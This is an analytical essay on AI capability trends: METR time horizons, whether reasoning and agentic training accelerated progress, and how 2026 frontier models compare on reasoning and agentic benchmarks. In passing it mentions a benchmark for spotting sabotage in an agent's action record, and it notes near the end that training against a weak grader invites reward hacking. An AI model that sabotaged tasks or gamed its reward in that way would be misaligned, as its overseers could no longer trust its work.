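A model can still do some reasoning without writing it out. In one experiment, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics question raised Astra's accuracy from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contained no useful information, but processing them gave the model more computation before it had to answer. Reasoning training may have improved the weights that determine what the model can do with that computation.

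METR's horizon of several hours and the horizon of a few minutes without a chain of thought were measured on different kinds of work, so the ratio between them doesn't show how much the chain of thought contributes. The tests without a chain of thought consist mostly of short questions, such as arithmetic, school exams, chess puzzles and sudoku, and the model gets none of the tools or feedback that METR's agents have. An agent with tools but no chain of thought could write intermediate results to a file and break a long task into many short decisions, so its horizon might be much longer than the time it can cover in one answer.

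Estimated horizons also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Among the 16 benchmarks that gave usable horizons for Astra, the estimates ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. METR likewise finds that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, although those for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software. A fair comparison would run one model on METR's tasks with its reasoning on and off, in a scaffold that suits both settings.

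## Did progress speed up because of reasoning training?

Time horizons began to grow faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, and reasoning training probably contributed. Its share is hard to measure because heavier reinforcement learning of every kind and more computation at run time arrived within the same few months. Larger base models don't seem to explain the speed-up by themselves, and AI help with AI research probably came too late to have started it. Growth was still fast in November 2026, although according to one argument the boost from reinforcement learning will fade in 2026 or 2027.

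### How large is the speed-up?

The doubling time depends on which years and which tasks go into the trend. METR fitted these trends when it released TH1.1 in January 2026:

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the first TH1.1 figure uses their TH1 horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) on TH2.

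The evidence for a speed-up since 2023 is weaker on TH1 than on TH1.1. On TH1, the interval for the doubling time includes the long-term value of 196 days, so the data are compatible with no change. On TH1.1, the whole interval is below 196 days, partly because METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Growth since 2024 looks faster on both suites, but those trends are based on fewer models.

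In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By those figures, most of the speed-up came in 2025, after o1, as one would expect if the new kinds of training caused it. But only a few models set records in any one year, so a single unusual estimate can change a yearly rate a lot.

Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to have produced the speed-up. ErnestScribbler found that such errors barely affect the doubling time, with one possible exception. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which only METR has the data to check. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

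A more serious worry is that part of the speed-up comes from the time-horizon scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI systems, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon across that whole range. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the full o1 in December 2024, just when growth seemed to accelerate.

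One way to check is to compare periods mostly outside that range. On TH1, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, a little over seven doublings in about four years, or one every six to seven months. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew from 94 to 289 minutes, or one doubling every four and a half months. Growth was therefore faster even where the scale is reliable, though the second period covers only seven months and depends heavily on the uncertain estimate for Opus 4.5.

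### Epoch AI's test

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a speed-up on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon on TH1.1
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

When the time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, and if growth speeds up, the line bends upward. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, which puts models tested on different exams on one scale.

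Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Others included a line with one bend, a quadratic and an exponential. The curve that bears most directly on reasoning training is a pair of straight lines:

$$y = \begin{cases} a_0 + b_0 t & \text{for models without reasoning training} \\ a_1 + b_1 t & \text{for reasoning models} \end{cases}$$

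Here *y* is the measure and *t* is the release date. If reasoning models continued the old trend, the two lines would coincide. If they brought a one-off jump, their line would start higher. If they also improved faster from one release to the next, $b_1$ would be larger than $b_0$.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted results for models it had not been fitted to. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI also checked whether a different curve ranked first when it dropped single models or blocks containing a tenth of the data.

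Epoch AI also tried several ways of choosing the data and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third filled in values between records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

Progress since 2023 on ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index was faster than a single straight line would predict. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. At that rate, a doubling time of nine months, for example, would fall to between three and four and a half months. But several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise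 growth rate.

This is good evidence of a speed-up, but much weaker evidence about its cause. Epoch AI cautions that its two groups differ in more than reasoning training. Within the same few months, developers began to use more computation at run time, more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and chains of thought. Most models that have set records since late 2024 are also reasoning models, so dividing models by type is nearly the same as dividing them by date. Anything else that began in late 2024, including large-scale agentic training, would also make the second line steeper.

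Tests without a chain of thought provide some separate evidence that reasoning contributed to the speed-up. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that when models must answer immediately, their time horizons double every 373 days, about half as fast as METR's. The two trends diverge after GPT-4. The researchers conclude that most gains since then have come from reasoning that models write out, rather than from what they can work out before producing any text.

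That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chain of thought, because the two trends come from different kinds of work. The interval for the doubling time also runs from 167 to 691 days, so the data don't firmly exclude METR's faster rate. GPT-6 Astra's later result is well above the yearly trend, which makes the slow rate even more doubtful.

### Why did WeirdML not speed up?

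WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's analysis, showed no acceleration. In one WeirdML task, a model receives 1,000 sets of 512 points. Some of the points in each set form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape. It gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, so it can't run small experiments between attempts.

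A single straight line predicted the WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on settings as restricted as WeirdML's. It also notes that only about a year of its WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

If progress on WeirdML really did not accelerate, that counts against the idea that reasoning training made models improve faster at hard problems in general. WeirdML problems take a good deal of reasoning, and a program scores them. Progress did accelerate on mathematics exams, which resemble the problems in reasoning training, and on METR's tasks, which resemble those in agentic training. This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning helps most with the kinds of work it includes.

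*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the same kind of results into time horizons. Nobody had timed people on the 17 tasks, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores. By this method, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8).

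The absolute horizons are not reliable. The author estimated human times for three of the tasks before seeing the language models' estimates, and came out three to eight times lower. Calibrating the other tasks' times with the author's estimates lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, so the growth rate is much less sensitive to the estimates than the horizons are.

The author sees no change of pace in 2024, but notes that there are too few earlier models to put much weight on this. Dividing the published horizons at the arrival of o1-preview gives a more interesting picture:

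| Period | Horizon at start and end | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview (September 2024) | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 6.2 to 37.7 hours | 2.6 | 6.5 |

These figures show a jump at the first reasoning model but no faster growth afterwards. On its other measures, Epoch AI found both a jump and faster growth. One possible explanation is that reasoning training brought a one-time gain on self-contained problems, while something else, such as agentic training, caused the continuing fast growth on METR's tasks.

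The evidence for a speed-up is only suggestive. The jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview looks fairly solid because their intervals do not overlap, but the growth rates before and after it are uncertain. GPT-4's horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 51 minutes, which makes the earlier growth rate very imprecise. Epoch AI's two-line fit also allowed for a jump, but a single line still predicted its WeirdML index better.

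### Was it a temporary boost?

Reinforcement learning may have sped up progress only because developers started with so little of it. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning and keeps the initial training on text the same size. The table shows what happens as it repeatedly multiplies the reinforcement learning by ten:

| Reinforcement learning | Initial training | Total | Total multiplied by |
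|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 99 | 109 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 99 | 199 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 | 5.5 |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total cost of training a model by only 9%, but the third multiplies it by five and a half. Once reinforcement learning is a large share of that cost, it can't grow much faster than the developer's overall budget. If the gains came from the cheap early increases, such as the tenfold increase from o1 to o3, progress should slow when those run out. This applies to both reasoning and agentic training, since both use reinforcement learning.

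On this view, the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The earlier gains would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, horizons would be

$$2^{24/3.5 - 24/7} \approx 11$$

times as long as they would have been otherwise.

The argument seemed to have some support in 2025. According to ryan_greenblatt, much more reinforcement learning that year brought only somewhat faster progress. OpenAI's models also improved more slowly from o3 to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than from o1-preview to o3.

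The evidence from 2026 is mostly against a slowdown, although the first results were ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, the best model would have reached about 6.8 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval began at 5.3 hours, so that result alone could not rule out a slowdown.

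In January, Cotra calculated that the long-term trend implied time horizons of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours, allowing for somewhat faster growth, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5, they would have reached 16 hours only in late October, but METR already had to warn in May that its task suite was unreliable above 16 hours.

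METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is the best evidence that the slowdown had not arrived. It is longer than the 89 days on TH1.1 since 2024, but the difference means little because METR changed this estimate by 20 days when it revised its tasks in January. A trend fitted across many releases also responds slowly to new results, so a slowdown that began in the autumn could still be hard to see.

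Continued fast growth would not prove that reinforcement learning still provides as large a boost as before, because larger models or AI help with research could have made up for a decline. The argument is also consistent with a slowdown in 2027, so the 2026 results are stronger evidence against the earlier date than against the mechanism.

Growth on real work may be slower than METR's tests suggest. Naam reports that the 80%-success horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but it comes from work that people wanted done.

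### Could larger base models explain it?

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is the closest public test of what scale does without reasoning training. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) described it as its largest model so far, with more initial training on text than GPT-4o. Its later training resembled GPT-4o's and included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, but GPT-4.5 was not one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

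METR had an early version for seven days and ran quick experiments in a scaffold designed for o1. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, between those of GPT-4o and o1. Compared with GPT-4o's nine minutes on TH1, that would be a gain of 1.7 doublings in nine and a half months, or one every five and a half months. So scale probably helped, at a pace close to the long-term trend. However, almost all of that gain is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

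Scale alone produced a shorter horizon than the new kinds of training did. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, had a horizon of 56 minutes, 0.9 doublings longer than GPT-4.5's. Even o1, released nearly three months before GPT-4.5, had a longer horizon, at about 39 minutes. The scaffold is unlikely to explain o1's whole advantage, since o1 also scored higher than GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's own benchmarks.

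Results on the hacking tests are more mixed. Within 12 attempts, GPT-4.5 solved 16% of OpenAI's college-level challenges, while o1-preview had solved none and o3 solved 68% two months later. A larger model can evidently beat an early reasoning model on some practical work, even if it falls behind a later one that was also trained to use tools.

GPT-4.5 doesn't show how much a larger base model adds when it also has reasoning and agentic training. A model that starts with more knowledge may gain more from the same training. The effects of scale and reinforcement learning would then depend on each other, and the total gain couldn't be divided neatly between them. The natural test would have been a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's training, but OpenAI never released one.

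### Did developers train for tasks that a program can score?

Epoch AI found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly tried to improve models in these areas, where programs can check the answers. The speed-up may therefore not extend to other work.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. When its researchers judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. This shows that automatic scores overstate how useful an agent is at a given time, but they would overstate the speed-up only if the gap between automatic scores and useful work were growing. METR's Thomas Kwa forecast in 2025 that the gap would grow, but the evidence on whether it is growing remains weak.

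In follow-up work, METR also found that time horizons grew exponentially in domains beyond its programming tasks. But the tasks in those domains also had measurable success criteria, so the results can't show how fast models improve at choosing a research direction or judging an argument.

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review called how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work the central question about METR's results. The November update included open-ended work for this reason, and the models did poorly on it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. A speed-up on checkable tasks only weakly supports the claim that AI may soon replace much of human knowledge work, which is what people share METR's graph to suggest, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

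WeirdML is also scored automatically but showed no acceleration, so automatic scoring alone does not explain the speed-up. How closely a test resembles the training probably matters too. The automatic-scoring explanation also overlaps with the reasoning-training one, because reasoning training depends on problems whose answers a program can check. It is mainly a reason to expect the speed-up to extend to fewer kinds of tasks.

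### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

AI that helps build its successors could speed up progress without any further change in training methods. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

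METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case its scores might be the better guide.

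METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this share very uncertain. If the causes add up and the pace doubled, AI help contributed 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times the old pace without it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential material could help other developers move faster. METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

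Larger models may account for part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph to separate Anthropic's Opus models from its larger Mythos models. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the data quite well. The remaining acceleration might come from Anthropic using Mythos internally. This reading depends on a guess that one of the unnamed models in METR's graph belongs to the Mythos family.

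Whatever its exact size, this effect came too late to explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024 and 2025. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of the earlier speed-up, and the doubling is in addition to it. METR also thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discusses no models earlier than those of July 2026 as plausibly past Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

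The time horizons also give no clear sign yet of a second speed-up as large as the one METR estimated at Anthropic. If every developer had doubled its pace in late 2025, one might expect a doubling time of roughly 45 to 65 days, half the TH1.1 doubling times for the periods since 2024 and since 2023. The TH2 figure is 110 days. The comparison is rough because the suites differ, METR found a smaller acceleration across all developers than at Anthropic, and an index of benchmark scores need not rise in step with the time horizon.

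## Do models of 2026 still divide into strong reasoners and strong agents?

The division between strong reasoners and strong agents has mostly faded among the best models of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is especially strong in mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 may have a small lead in software engineering, but each is near the top in both fields. Results differ more from one agentic test to another, and those differences don't track reasoning ability. The leading models are still weak at work that requires judgment and gives little feedback, which neither reasoning training nor agentic training suits well.

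### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by subject. Astra scored 166 on the full index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, three points behind Fable 5.1. This looks like a weaker version of the contrast between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

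The statistical model behind the ECI, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,(C - D)}}$$

This is the same kind of curve as METR's, with ability in place of the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. Fitting the curve finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks. The subject indices use only benchmarks in mathematics or software engineering. Each uses fewer benchmarks than the full ECI, so a single unusual result can move it further.

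Three points is a small gap, 15% of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which the scale sets at 130 and 150. According to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so three points is about two and a half months of progress. The index can also shift by that much as new results come in. Lee gives Astra 166, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, gives it 169.

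Other programming comparisons of the two models differ from Lee's. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both models at 62 on its index of coding agents and 53 on its general index. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows Astra ahead on all five programming tests with scores for both models, though sometimes by only a point or two. OpenAI chose those tests and reported the best score at any effort setting, so its figures are not neutral either. Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks.

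Astra's lead in mathematics is clearer but also rests on little data. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, Astra scored 97.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Those percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41. But Fable 5.1 did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, scoring 65.0% to Astra's 57.2% when both models could use tools.

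Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may differ more in how they work than in what they can do. On GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra rated about 45 points below Sol there on the Elo scale used in chess, so it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. However, it rated about 90 points above Sol on AA-Briefcase, which consists of multi-week projects with thousands of source files. Taking fewer turns evidently doesn't prevent a model from doing well on long projects.

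By November, the two companies were even closer. *The Epoch Brief* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174 on the full ECI, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Models with different strengths can reach the same total, so the tie doesn't show that their mathematics and software scores are equal.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

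One general ability explains much more of the variation in scores across many models and benchmarks than any contrast between reasoning and acting does. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) showed this with principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the benchmark scores, called components, that capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

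The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems, so a model that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities there are.

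The second component contrasts agentic tasks with vision and advanced mathematics. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
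| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

Epoch AI does not report how much of the variance the second component explains. It compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second was only "borderline significant", and the rest looked like noise.

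A colleague of the author recognised the pattern as "Claude", which gave the component its name. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

Reasoning training is unlikely to have caused this split. The three GPT-4o models are not reasoning models, yet they are at the same end as GPT-5 and o4-mini. The two models with the highest values, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do not write a long chain of thought either. The component seems to reflect something each company did across several generations of models, with or without reasoning training. It is independent of general capability, so it shows only the balance of a model's strengths. GPT-5, for example, was a strong agent for its time but was even stronger at mathematics and vision.

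The general component may look larger than it is. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which probably makes the data more regular. Including models released years apart has a similar effect, because they differ on almost any task. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. It cautions that the spread of release dates helps explain high correlations on tests such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, even where current models differ.

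Among four early models, GPT-4o scored 9% on the AIME mathematics exam and had a TH1 horizon of 9 minutes, o1-preview scored 45% with a horizon of 22 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61% with 56 minutes, and o1 scored 74% with 39 minutes. The high rank correlation between score and horizon, 0.8, comes entirely from GPT-4o and o1-preview being worse than the other two on both measures. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were released less than three months apart, and o1 had the higher AIME score but the shorter horizon.

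Studies have also disagreed about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, of two analyses from 2023, one found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other found a single general factor. The number found depends on which models and tests are included, so the weak second component in Epoch AI's data does not establish that reasoning and acting are the same ability.

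A general factor could reflect one underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything, or many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds and notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both. It takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments also suggests the contingent view, although training in those environments might still improve other skills.

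One way to find out would be to test models on an unusual task nobody had trained them for and see whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model's training included. WeirdML may be close to such a test, and its weight on the general component was a normal 0.26. Over a long enough period, though, almost any test on which newer models do better would have a normal weight.

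### Time horizons outside programming

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a larger gap between computer use and the other subjects than between reasoning and programming. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In March 2025, the best horizon for operating a computer was about 50 times shorter. If reasoning and agentic ability had been far apart, one would have expected much shorter horizons on METR's software tasks, where the model acts over many steps, than on exam questions.

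The computer-use figure fits other results from 2025. According to Epoch AI, people succeed at about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld and take a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems that year scored a little over 40%. A model that fails more than half of a set of tasks that take people about two minutes has a horizon of roughly two minutes or less, which is consistent with the computer-use figure of 100 minutes divided by 50, or two minutes.

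Poor tools may have caused much of this gap. METR cites the OSWorld paper's finding that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with planning or reasoning. But the horizon was also about 50 times shorter on WebArena, where the model receives the structure of a web page as text, so inaccurate clicks can't explain the whole gap.

By September 2026, models had become much better at computer use. Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for Sol. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they can't be converted into a time horizon. They suggest that Claude no longer has a clear advantage in computer use, which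 was a large part of "Claudiness".

### Does exam rank predict agentic rank?

Time horizons and exam scores both rise over time, so a fair test needs models from about the same period. Between February and May 2026, METR added four models to its chart: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But its estimates are too imprecise to rank them meaningfully.

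If another model's estimate were as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the two horizons would have to differ by a factor of about 2.7 to be distinguishable. When METR added Mythos Preview, it also added a warning about measurements above 16 hours. The order of these models on the chart therefore cannot show whether their time horizons are linked to their reasoning scores.

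Benchmark scores offer a rough test of whether models still divide this way. The table uses figures from OpenAI for six models that were current in September 2026. GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath mainly test reasoning, while Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE test the model as a programming agent.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 57.9% | 74.1% |
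| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | 19.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 44.5% | 69.9% |

Models' ranks on the GPQA science questions barely correlate with their ranks on Terminal-Bench (0.06). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is the extreme case, ranking second on GPQA and last by a wide margin on Terminal-Bench. But GPQA rank has a correlation of 0.81 with DeepSWE rank, and among the five models with scores on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation is 0.62.

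The two agentic tests, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, have a correlation of only 0.03. If models divided into strong reasoners and strong agents, the two tests should rank them similarly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash looks like a weak agent on one and a strong agent on the other.

This comparison covers only six models, and many of the differences are small. All six score within four points of each other on GPQA, and four are within a point and a half on DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis found the opposite order for OpenAI's two models on DeepSWE, with 72% for Sol and 68% for Astra. But the gaps on Terminal-Bench are far too large to dismiss this way, and they are the best evidence here that a model can be excellent at hard questions and mediocre at some agentic work.

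The ARC-AGI puzzles give a second example. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it has to explore an unfamiliar game and learn the rules by acting. Sol and Opus 5 both scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Opus 5 scored 30% and Sol less than 20%. Astra then scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ARC-AGI-3 score may be partly due to the software around it, because OpenAI ran it in its own harness with two changed settings. Still, models that were only just out of date were much better at inferring rules from examples than at learning them by acting, and on these puzzles that gap disappeared with a single release.

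### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra's training

OpenAI said that it did not train o1-preview to run code or edit files. Its account of Astra does not distinguish between reinforcement learning on problems that need only an answer and reinforcement learning on tasks that need many actions. The announcement credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about one page to data and training, compared with nearly 30 on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

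Where OpenAI does describe specific training, it groups the training by the kind of work customers want. Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", which OpenAI connects with multi-step workflows and with producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. This was probably agentic training, though OpenAI does not explain how it rewarded the model or how much of this training it did. OpenAI also trained Astra to include only the context that an output needs.

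Some apparent gains in agentic ability may come from the software around the model rather than the model itself. Compaction, Codex's usual way of shortening a long session, can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. With Astra, Codex can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier text. OpenAI presents this as a new feature of Codex and does not mention training Astra to use it.

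The long chain of thought that set o1 apart is also becoming a less reliable sign of a reasoning model. OpenAI found that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third of Sol's tokens per task on the coding-agent index and scored seven points higher.

Other developers have also combined training for reasoning with training for acting. Kimi K3, for example, has a single token budget for reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI still released a separate programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early 2026, but the company presents the general-purpose Astra as its best model for software engineering. Readers can no longer use such announcements to sort models, even roughly, into those trained for reasoning and those trained for acting.

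### Judgment without quick feedback

The tests described so far all have either answers that a program can check or a score that arrives soon after the attempt. In its November 2026 update, METR also tried tasks with neither, and models did poorly both at designing evaluations and at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks because they matter for automating AI research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing.

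Newer models are better at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". But METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Strong general scores don't guarantee good results on a company's real work either. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two best models on the ECI, but none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

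Neither kind of training addresses this weakness directly, because both need a grader. Reasoning training has no agreed answer to reward when the question is whether an evaluation will be useful. Agentic training helps when a test fails or a command returns an error, but much less when the first sign of a bad decision comes months later.

Human experts could do the grading, but it would take too much time. If a training run needed 100,000 attempts at designing an evaluation, and a researcher took an hour to judge each one, the grading would take one person 50 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Grading research directions would take even longer, since each attempt might take months to show a result.

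A developer could instead train a second model to imitate the experts' judgments and use it as the grader. In METR's test with philosophical arguments, models did much the same job as such a grader and did it worse than people. Training against a weak grader also makes reward hacking more likely.

Some improvement may come without a suitable grader. Opus 5.5's progress could reflect better general ability, more knowledge of how researchers design evaluations, or training on similar work that Anthropic has not described. A model that reasons better might also notice a flaw in its own design before anyone else sees it. METR's ratings show that the designs improved over a year, but not which of these was responsible.
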